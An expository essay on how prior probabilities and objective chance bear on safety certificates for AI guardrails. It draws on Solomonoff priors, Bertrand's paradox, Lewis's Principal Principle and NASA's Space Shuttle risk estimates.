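Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. If someone writes a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of writing a particular program of L bits is 2^−L, so every extra bit halves it. These chances add up to at most 1 over all programs, provided that no complete program is the beginning of another. *Solomonoff's prior* gives any sequence of data the chance that such a random program will produce it. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce more output.

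This prior is a precise form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier description of the Scientist AI, uses a prior of this kind and says every question has a "unique correct probability (according to the world model)". But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and the paper leaves the choice of language open.

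Suppose two theories of the grid fit all the data equally well. On the ordinary theory, the risk of a blackout is negligible, but on the other, a hidden fault makes it one in 100 per year. One programming language has a built-in command for "every line trips at once", and another does not.

| | Without the command | With the command |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bits needed to describe the hidden fault | 30 | 10 |
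| Weight of the hidden fault, relative to the ordinary theory | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly blackout probability that it adds | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The difference of 20 bits is equivalent to two and a half characters of text at eight bits per character. It changes the theory's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is enough for the controller to easily meet its limit in one language and exceed it tenfold in the other.

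A length-based prior also does not easily give the true theory the weight of 0.001 used in the harm bound example. Only a program of nine bits or fewer has that much weight, and nine bits is little more than one typed character.

Bengio expects theories already written down to get more weight than new ones, because a program can refer to them. Picking out one entry in an encyclopedia of eight million takes 23 bits, whereas spelling out the same theory might take thousands. This is sensible, since many published theories have survived testing, but it makes the prior depend on what people have written about. A kind of accident nobody has described would start with far less weight than a familiar one, even though a guardrail is most useful against accidents nobody has foreseen.

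### Do the data outweigh the language?

The usual defence is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another with the help of a translator, so changing the language lengthens a theory by at most the length of the translator. If a predictor uses Solomonoff's prior on a sequence that some program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the language therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

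This is reassuring for a system that makes a billion harmless predictions and can learn from its errors, but much less so if one of the extra mistakes could black out a city. The translator may also be thousands of bits long.

When harm is rare, data correct a prior slowly. Suppose the yearly probability of a blackout is one in 10,000 on one theory and one in a million on another, and the language gives the riskier theory an undeserved 20-bit advantage. Each year without a blackout shifts the odds by only about 0.01 per cent, so it would take some 140,000 such years to cancel the advantage. If the safer theory had the undeserved advantage instead, each blackout would shift the odds a hundredfold, and three in quick succession would be enough, but the guardrail would have failed three times by then.

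Data can't favor either of two theories that predict the same observations, like the two that disagree about whether harm means a blackout or a recorded blackout. In their 2024 paper on the harm bound, Bengio and colleagues note that such theories keep their original ratio of weights, so any advantage one theory got from the choice of language would last.

Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, an imaginary agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They showed that a bad choice of programming language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed plan. They construct a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the plan but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The agent therefore follows the plan unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While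 it follows the plan, it sees no evidence against this world, so the world keeps its weight.

The programming language behind such a prior need not look very strange. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent sticks to the plan whenever the plan's expected reward is above 0.001, ordinary programs are only about ten bits longer in the rigged language. Translating programs from the rigged language into an ordinary one takes more bits, because the translator has to contain the plan.

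LawZero's Predictor does not choose actions, so these results do not apply to it directly. But a guardrail determines which commands the controller can try. If the prior makes a harmless command look disastrous, the guardrail will block it every time, and the controller will never collect the evidence that could show the command is harmless.

A natural choice of language would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank computers by how easily they simulate one another. He imagined moving at random from computer to computer, favouring short translators, and counting how often each one came up in the long run. He proved that no such long-run distribution exists. Another suggestion is to allow only languages with short translators to and from a reference language, but someone then has to choose the reference language.

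### Indifference and its paradoxes

The oldest proposal for fixing a prior by reason alone is the *principle of indifference*, also called the principle of insufficient reason. The principle gives possibilities equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. Laplace relied on it, and so did Jeffreys when there were finitely many possibilities.

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the principle of indifference can contradict itself. He considered the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If both ends of the chord are equally likely to lie anywhere on the circle, the probability is 1/3. If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to take any value up to the radius, it is 1/2. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to lie anywhere inside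 the circle, it is 1/4. The answers differ because each calculation spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities.

The same thing happens with accident rates. Say an engineer knows only that a controller's blackout rate lies between one in a million and one in 1,000 per year. This is the same as knowing that the average time between blackouts lies between 1,000 and a million years.

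| The prior is flat in | Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| the rate | 90% | 500 in a million |
| the square root of the rate (Jeffreys) | 71% | 344 in a million |
| the logarithm of the rate | 33% | 145 in a million |
| the time between blackouts | 0.9% | 7 in a million |

An engineer who puts a uniform prior on failure times gets a mean 72 times lower than one who puts a uniform prior on failure rates from the same information.

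Jaynes answered Bertrand in 1973. The problem does not specify the size or exact position of the circle, so the answer should not depend on them. Only the method that gives 1/2 meets this requirement, and it also matches the result of throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. A similar argument applies to an unknown rate. If the engineer has no information about the time scale, the prior should have the same form in hours as in years, and only the prior that is flat in the logarithm of the rate does. Unfortunately, this prior gives no proper answer when there have been no accidents.

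Jaynes's more general rule was *maximum entropy*. The entropy of a set of probabilities,

−Σ p log p,

measures how evenly they are spread. One lists what one knows as constraints and picks the probabilities with the highest entropy that satisfy them. If the only information about a die is that its average is 4.5 instead of 3.5, the rule gives a one about 5 per cent and a six about 35 per cent.

For a continuous quantity such as a rate, the rule still needs a scale on which to measure evenness. Atwood maximised entropy on the square-root scale. Maximising it on the rate itself, with the same mean m, gives a prior equivalent to observing one accident in 1/m years. If m is one accident per 10,000 years and 10,000 years pass without an accident, the updated mean is 33 accidents per million years with Atwood's prior and 50 with the other. Maximum entropy therefore avoids Bertrand's paradox only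 if something else determines the scale.

### Two Williamsons

The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a modern form of objective Bayesianism based on three norms. Credences should obey the rules of probability, fit the evidence about chances, and otherwise be *equivocal*, or as close as possible to treating the basic outcomes alike. When new evidence arrives, one applies the norms again to the total evidence and does not have to update an old prior.

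Equivocation is cautious about rare accidents. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of a blackout this year lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. The basic outcomes are "blackout" and "no blackout", so the credence should be as close to one half as the evidence allows, which is one in 1,000. On this view, designers can lower the number only by finding evidence that lowers the upper limit.

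That would suit a regulator, but the result depends on the list of outcomes. Williamson accepts that it depends on the language used to describe the situation, and argues that a language can contain knowledge about the world. He also allows that more than one credence can be sufficiently equivocal, so two people who follow all three norms may still hold different credences.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, answers the question of whose probability it is most directly. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that the *evidential probability* of a claim is its probability given everything one knows. It is calculated from an initial probability, which measures how plausible the claim is in itself, before any investigation. This initial probability is not anyone's actual credence, or even that of an imagined perfect reasoner.

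An evidential probability is still relative to someone's knowledge, and only truths can be known. If engineers wrongly believe that a sensor works, what they believe is not part of their evidence, even if they have excellent reasons for believing it. A certificate that relies on the sensor would misstate the evidential probability from the day they signed it, though they could not have noticed the error.

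Williamson offers no formula for the initial probabilities and does not think the theory needs one. This is reasonable in a theory of what evidence is, since people can talk about temperature before they have thermometers. But the theory does not help a regulator decide whether the evidential probability of a blackout is one in a million or one in 10,000.

### A convention

Jeffreys at first thought that the evidence fixes a single right probability, and in 1931 he wrote that anyone who assigned a different one was "simply wrong". By 1955, as Kass and Wasserman show, he thought there might be many equally good rules, and that scientists could settle on one by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when the statistician Leonard Savage objected that nobody could define what it means to "know nothing".

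For measurements with unknown means and an unknown spread, Jeffreys's general rule implied that 30 measurements would determine each of ten means as precisely as they would a single mean. He found this unacceptable and changed the rule for such cases.

Later statisticians have mostly defended formal priors on similar grounds. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo chooses the prior that gives the data the greatest possible influence on the result. For a single accident rate, this *reference prior* is the same as the Jeffreys prior. He says reference priors are "not descriptions of personal beliefs" and proposes them as agreed standards for scientific communication.

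A subjectivist such as de Finetti or Savage would answer that the committee still chose the prior. Nobody is obliged to believe a number because it came from the official formula, and someone who knows more about the equipment should not believe it. The comparison with units is also weaker than it looks, because measuring a road in miles instead of kilometres does not change its length, while changing from the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior halves the estimated risk of a controller with no recorded failures.

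Kass (2006) takes a position between the two, regarding subjectivism as the proper foundation for Bayesian statistics but accepting default priors. His reason is that in scientific work he would hesitate to report a posterior unless the data outweighed every relevant prior. By that standard, nobody should report a one-in-a-million blackout rate after only a few thousand years without a blackout.

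A regulator may still need a rule before the data are that strong, and it can choose a prior by convention. If every company must use the same prior, and the regulator announces it before the tests begin, no company can pick one that favours its own design. Outsiders can repeat the calculation, and the regulator can compare applicants fairly even if the absolute figures are doubtful.

A regulator can also compare conventions by how often their upper limits would fall below the true rate, a test that Kass recommends. With a flat prior, the 95 per cent upper limit after a clean record is 3.0/T. In repeated trials, limits calculated with this prior are too low at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the true rate is. The Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of 1.9/T after a clean record. If the true rate is just above this, the record will be clean about 15 per cent of the time, and the limit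 will then be too low. A regulator who most wants to avoid underestimating the rate therefore has a reason to prefer the flat prior for upper limits, and this reason does not depend on anyone's opinion about the controller.

A convention would be harder to justify for program-length priors. A regulator could require every applicant to use the same programming language, which would stop companies from adding convenient commands. But the test of repeated trials requires many systems whose true risks eventually become known, as happens with pumps and valves, and theories of how the whole world works have no such record. If the agreed language produced what Bengio and colleagues call "a bad prior", every applicant's Pₙ would be wrong in the same way.

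## The Space Shuttle: when an official figure should set belief

A regulator who makes every applicant use the same prior gets comparable figures, but still has to decide whether to believe them. NASA had official figures of this kind for the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that carried astronauts into orbit from 1981 to 2011. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. A rubber seal called an *O-ring* had failed in a joint of one of its two solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was.

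### Two estimates and 135 flights

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the probability of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers' figure was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

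Estimates for single parts differed in the same way. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, though only three times in the second half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A flight takes about 500 seconds of engine time, so this comes to one failure per 500 flights for each engine. NASA's engineers estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management 1 in 100,000.

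A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

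The shuttles went on to make 135 flights. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, counts 133 successes and two losses, the other being *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. If each flight has the same independent chance p of ending in a loss, then

P(two or more losses) = 1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135p(1 − p)¹³⁴.

The probability of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39 per cent on the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, and 0.9 in a million on the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. Someone who started at a thousand to one in favour of the managers should therefore have finished at about 260 to one in favour of the engineers.

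Before *Challenger*, the flight record was almost no help in choosing between the engineers' figure and the managers'. The shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, and the probability of that was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and nearly 100 per cent if the managers were.

The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. In 2011 NASA's safety office in Houston estimated what the risk of losing a shuttle had been on the early flights. According to collectSPACE, a space history website, the estimate was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of *Challenger*. On those figures, NASA had only a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. The expected number of losses in 25 flights was 2.6. NASA lost one shuttle, but the chance of losing no more than one was still about a quarter.

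These estimates also come from a model, though one that NASA had improved with 30 years of experience. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used it to trace the risk over the whole programme. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents exposed its causes, and ended almost ten times lower.

### The Principal Principle

Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, called his rule that credence should follow known chance the *Principal Principle* because it seemed to him to capture everything we know about chance. As a formula, it is

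C(A | X and E) = x.

A is an event, such as the loss of a shuttle, and X is the claim that the chance of A at a given time is x. C gives the credences of a reasonable person who has not yet learned anything, and E is any evidence *admissible* at that time. So anyone who is sure that a launch has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in a loss, and has only admissible evidence, should have a credence of 1 in 100 that the shuttle will be lost.

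Evidence is admissible if it affects one's credence in an outcome only by affecting one's credence about the chance of that outcome. Lewis had no complete definition, but he thought that information about history up to the time in question normally qualifies, as does information about how chances depend on that history. Suppose a coin has a displaced centre of mass and has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. Most people would conclude that it is biased, but someone who somehow stayed certain that the next toss had a 50 per cent chance of heads should still have a credence of 50 per cent in heads. A witness's report after the toss that the coin landed heads is inadmissible, and one should then be nearly sure of heads, whatever the chance was beforehand.

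Philosophers still disagree about what counts as admissible. In *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, Meacham (2005) raises this disagreement as an objection, because the content of the principle depends on what is admissible.

Chances also change over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork to choose a path. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78 per cent at 11:45.

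People rarely know a chance exactly. When they don't, they should average its possible values, weighting each by their credence in it, as reactor analysts do with core damage frequencies.

All this assumes that a launch has a chance between zero and one. If the outcome was already determined, such a chance can exist only at a coarser level of description, like the chances proposed for the drone's airspace.

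### What the damaged seals were evidence of

On several flights before the *Challenger* disaster, hot gas had eroded O-rings or blown past them. This damage was evidence that the official figure was not the actual chance of failure on the next launch. On Lewis's account, the damage was admissible evidence because it happened before the launch, so it could not have changed the credence of anyone who already knew that chance.

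To see the size of the effect, suppose an engineer begins with 99 per cent credence in the managers' figure. Suppose also that badly designed joints damage a seal on every second flight.

| | Chance of loss is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of loss is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence at first | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of a damaged seal on one flight | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Credence after one damaged seal | 17% | 83% |

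The engineer's credence that the next flight will end in a loss rises from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 120. The whole increase comes from the change in the engineer's credences about the chance of a loss.

NASA officials found the same damage more reassuring. The erosion had reached a third of the seal's radius, and in a test the seal had failed only when cut one radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, there is no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

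Officials also predicted the erosion with a formula fitted to measurements on a similar material. Some of the measured values were twice what the formula gave, so a predicted erosion of one third of the radius could have been two thirds from this error alone. Nor did the formula allow for the unpredictable strength of the gas jet.

The Principal Principle applies to the chance of the event one is deciding about. As in the labyrinth, that chance can be far from a figure given earlier. A manager might have replied that 1 in 100,000 was an average and that *Challenger*'s launch was unusual. The morning was much colder than at any earlier launch, and, as Jones notes, engineers had warned that this was dangerous. Even a correct average would therefore have been the wrong number to use in deciding whether to launch that morning.

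A manager who remained certain that the chance was 1 in 100,000 despite the eroded seals would have been ignoring evidence against that belief. This mistake would not have broken the Principal Principle, which concerns only what follows from a belief about chance.

### From the model's figure to a credence

A certificate gives the probability of harm inside a world model, and nobody should adopt that number as a credence without asking whether it is also the chance. For the Trinity test, where the calculation itself left no risk, only the chance of a flaw mattered. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which a journal published in 2010, also include the risk that remains if the argument is sound:

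P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a regulator is 99.9 per cent sure of a model that gives the grid controller a harm probability of one in a million per year. If the model is wrong, the regulator would put the probability at 1 per cent. The sum is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the one-in-a-thousand doubt. If the designers improved the controller until the model gave one in a billion, the total would fall only to 10 in a million. Halving the doubt about the model would lower it to 6.

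A doubt of 0.1 per cent is not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Even hospitals, where a mistake can kill, get the dose wrong in 1 or 2 per cent of the cases researchers have checked.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in a theory, in a model and in a calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory led him to estimate the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. For the grid, the theory of how lines overheat might be wrong, the model might leave out a substation, or the verifier's code might contain a mistake.

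Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. A safety study for the Brookhaven particle collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly risk that the collider would destroy the Earth in one particular way below two in a billion. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 per cent. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody could have observed anything else. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected limit was lower, one in a trillion per year.

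*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at the Large Hadron Collider spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that a black hole made there would cause a disaster. If someone had a credence of one in a trillion that the argument was flawed, and one in a trillion that disaster would follow if it was, they would still arrive at 10⁻²⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times higher.

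When a calculated risk is as low as one in a billion, an error in the calculation probably means the true risk is higher, because almost any other answer would be higher. Ord and colleagues accept that when the figure is moderate, the true risk could equally well be lower.

The weakest part of the sum is the probability of harm if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that we usually have very little idea what it is. In the grid example, the total is about 1 in a million if this probability is 1 in a million, and about 1,000 in a million if it is 1. A regulator can learn something about it by asking what would happen if the model were wrong. For example, simple relays that disconnect an overloaded line, whatever the controller commands, reduce the harm from errors that nobody has thought of.

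Independent arguments also help. If two independent models each give one in a million and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the probability that both are wrong is one in a million, and the total falls to about 1.01 in a million. But two teams that took their data from the same faulty sensors would not be independent, because the same fault could make both models wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues build an allowance for model error at each step into their guarantee. This allowance is stricter than the sum above in one respect, because it counts every such error as harm. If the controller works in daily steps, a yearly limit of one in a million requires an error probability below about 2.7 in a billion per day. If only one error in 100 leads to a blackout, the error probability could be 100 times larger and still meet the yearly limit. The allowance also assumes a new risk of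 error each day, so it does not suit doubt about a permanent mistake in the model.

### When to defer to an expert

The regulator needs some basis for its figure of 99.9 per cent. In the 1980s Haim Gaifman described treating a source of probabilities as an expert, which means adopting the expert's probability for an event on learning what it is. On this view, chance is the best expert. Bas van Fraassen proposed treating one's own future credences the same way. An engineer who knows that tomorrow's test results will lead to a credence of 1 in 100 should have that credence today. The rule fails for people who expect their judgement to be impaired tomorrow, whether by drink or by pressure to approve a launch.

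A certifier earns this kind of trust with a track record. NASA's record on launch risks was poor even after it resumed calculating them. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, compare studies from about a dozen years after the first shuttle flight with the risk NASA calculated after the last one. The earlier studies put the risk many times too low, which the paper attributes largely to leaving out human mistakes. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, find that new rockets generally fail more often on early flights than analysts predict, because the analysts model a mature rocket whose early faults have been fixed. A new AI system would also have early faults that engineers had not yet fixed.

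No certifier can have a record showing that its one-in-a-million predictions come true at that rate. But Ord and colleagues suggest checking the same model's predictions of smaller, more common accidents. If a world model predicts 50 power line failures a year and the grid actually has 200, nobody should trust its figure for blackouts.

Deference is also unreasonable when one has evidence that the expert lacks. The philosopher Ned Hall later distinguished experts who know more from those who are better at judging what evidence means. One can still ask the second kind of expert about one's own evidence, by requesting the probability of a loss *given* eroded seals. A certifier can answer such a question about the grid only if the world model can represent the new fact. If every sensor in the model is perfect, the model gives no probability for a blackout after a sensor has failed.

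The last condition is that nobody has selected the certificate because it was favourable. Suppose each study of a system is equally likely to estimate the risk as ten times too low, correct, or ten times too high. A single study is then too low a third of the time. If a company commissions ten independent studies and publishes only the lowest result, the published figure is too low 98 per cent of the time, even if every analyst is honest. A regulator therefore needs to know how many studies the company commissioned.

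NASA's figures fail this test badly. According to Jones, a study for a launch with plutonium on board found that boosters of this type had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, and its space centre in Houston later put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. The habit went back to the Apollo programme, when analysts gave the Moon landings less than a 5 per cent chance of success and NASA's administrator stopped the calculations because "the numbers could do irreparable harm".

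A warning needs much less trust than a reassurance. Someone who gave the engineers' 1 in 100 only 10 per cent credence, and otherwise accepted 1 in 100,000, should have put the risk of a loss at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares *Challenger* with the risk of disaster from AI. Neither risk could be estimated from large statistical trials, and the paper argues that decision-makers have to use experts' rough and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. It also says that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those estimates can matter without being as reliable as a certificate of one in a million would have to be.

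### Hall's New Principle

The Principal Principle leads to a contradiction if chances depend on what eventually happens, as they do in Lewis's theory, which takes them from the best summary of the world's whole history. In a crude version of that theory, the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight is the share of all 135 flights that end in a loss, or 2/135. Before the first flight, the chance of 135 safe flights was therefore (133/135)¹³⁵, or 13 per cent. By the Principal Principle, someone who knew that the chance per flight was 2/135 should have had a credence of 13 per cent in a perfect record. But a perfect record would have made the share of losses zero, not 2/135, so the same person should have had a credence of zero.

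Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*, resolved the contradiction by changing the rule. If T is the true theory of chance and P gives the chances according to it, then

C(A | T) = P(A | T),

where C already takes account of history so far. One no longer adopts the theory's chance for an event, but its chance for the event on the assumption that the theory is true. In the example, T implies exactly two losses, so the probability of a perfect record given T is zero, as it should be. This is the *New Principle*, and Lewis accepted a version of it in the same year.

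The two rules agree for a single flight, since both give a probability of 2/135 that the first flight is one of the two losses. They differ noticeably only for events that would be strong evidence against the theory. Peter Vranas argued in 2004 that the old and new principles are compatible. The problem does not arise for propensities, because a tendency of the booster joints would be the same whatever happened on later flights.

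### What an upper limit requires

The certificate for the grid gives an upper limit, not an exact chance. If the regulator is certain that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, every value in Lewis's average is at most one in a million, so the regulator's credence must be too. A regulator who thinks the verifier used very cautious assumptions might reasonably have a much lower credence, such as one in a billion.

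This is enough for a rule that permits any system below a limit, but not for choosing between two controllers with the same certificate, because one might be a thousand times safer than the other.

The regulator is in a worse position if the limit itself is uncertain. As with the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, the regulator must then add the probability that the limit fails to the limit. With a limit of one in a million and a one in 1,000 probability that it fails, the credence in harm could be as high as 1,001 in a million. The earlier total of 11 in a million assumed a 1 per cent probability of harm if the model is wrong. A company that reports "below one in a million, with 99.9 per cent confidence" has therefore justified a yearly limit of only about one in 1,000, and only if the confidence is a credence that the regulator shares.

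### Why chance should guide belief

Lewis did not prove the Principal Principle. He appealed to examples such as the coin and asked that any theory of chance be compatible with the principle. He later complained that nobody had explained why people should base their beliefs on a bare propensity, a tendency behind the visible facts. Defenders of propensities can reply that guiding belief is part of what a tendency is, just as a fragile glass is one that people should expect to break if they drop it, but this only restates the principle.

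Those who base chances on the actual record have a better explanation, at least for long series. Suppose an insurer had sold a policy on every shuttle flight that paid $1 million if the shuttle was lost. At the managers' figure, the fair price was $10 per flight, so the insurer would have collected $1,350 and paid out $2 million. At 2/135, the fair price was about $14,800, and the insurer would have broken even. If chances must roughly match frequencies, people whose credences match the chances will do well over many bets. The argument is weaker for a single flight, and weaker still for the single release of an AI system, which may not belong to any such series.

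In 2012 Richard Pettigrew based his argument on accuracy instead. De Finetti's penalty for forecasters is smaller the closer a credence comes to the outcome. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 100, a credence of 1 in 100 has the lowest expected penalty, even for a single flight. But the expected penalty is an average weighted by the chances, so a sceptic who doubts that chances should guide belief can also doubt that we should use this average to choose a credence.

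If the principle holds, it may imply more than Lewis thought. Jon Williamson and three colleagues argued that it implies a form of the principle of indifference, which would give objective Bayesians a new defence of their priors. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects the argument.

De Finetti denied that there are any chances for credence to follow. Spohn's *Chance and Necessity* reinterprets this position so that we can still talk about chance, as something we project onto the world from our credences. The Principal Principle then needs no deep explanation, because chance is itself a kind of credence. But a regulator who takes this view cannot say that the model's figure of one in a million is 99.9 per cent likely to match a chance that exists in the world. The 99.9 per cent would have to mean something else, such as the regulator's confidence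 that no later evidence would give reason to abandon the model.
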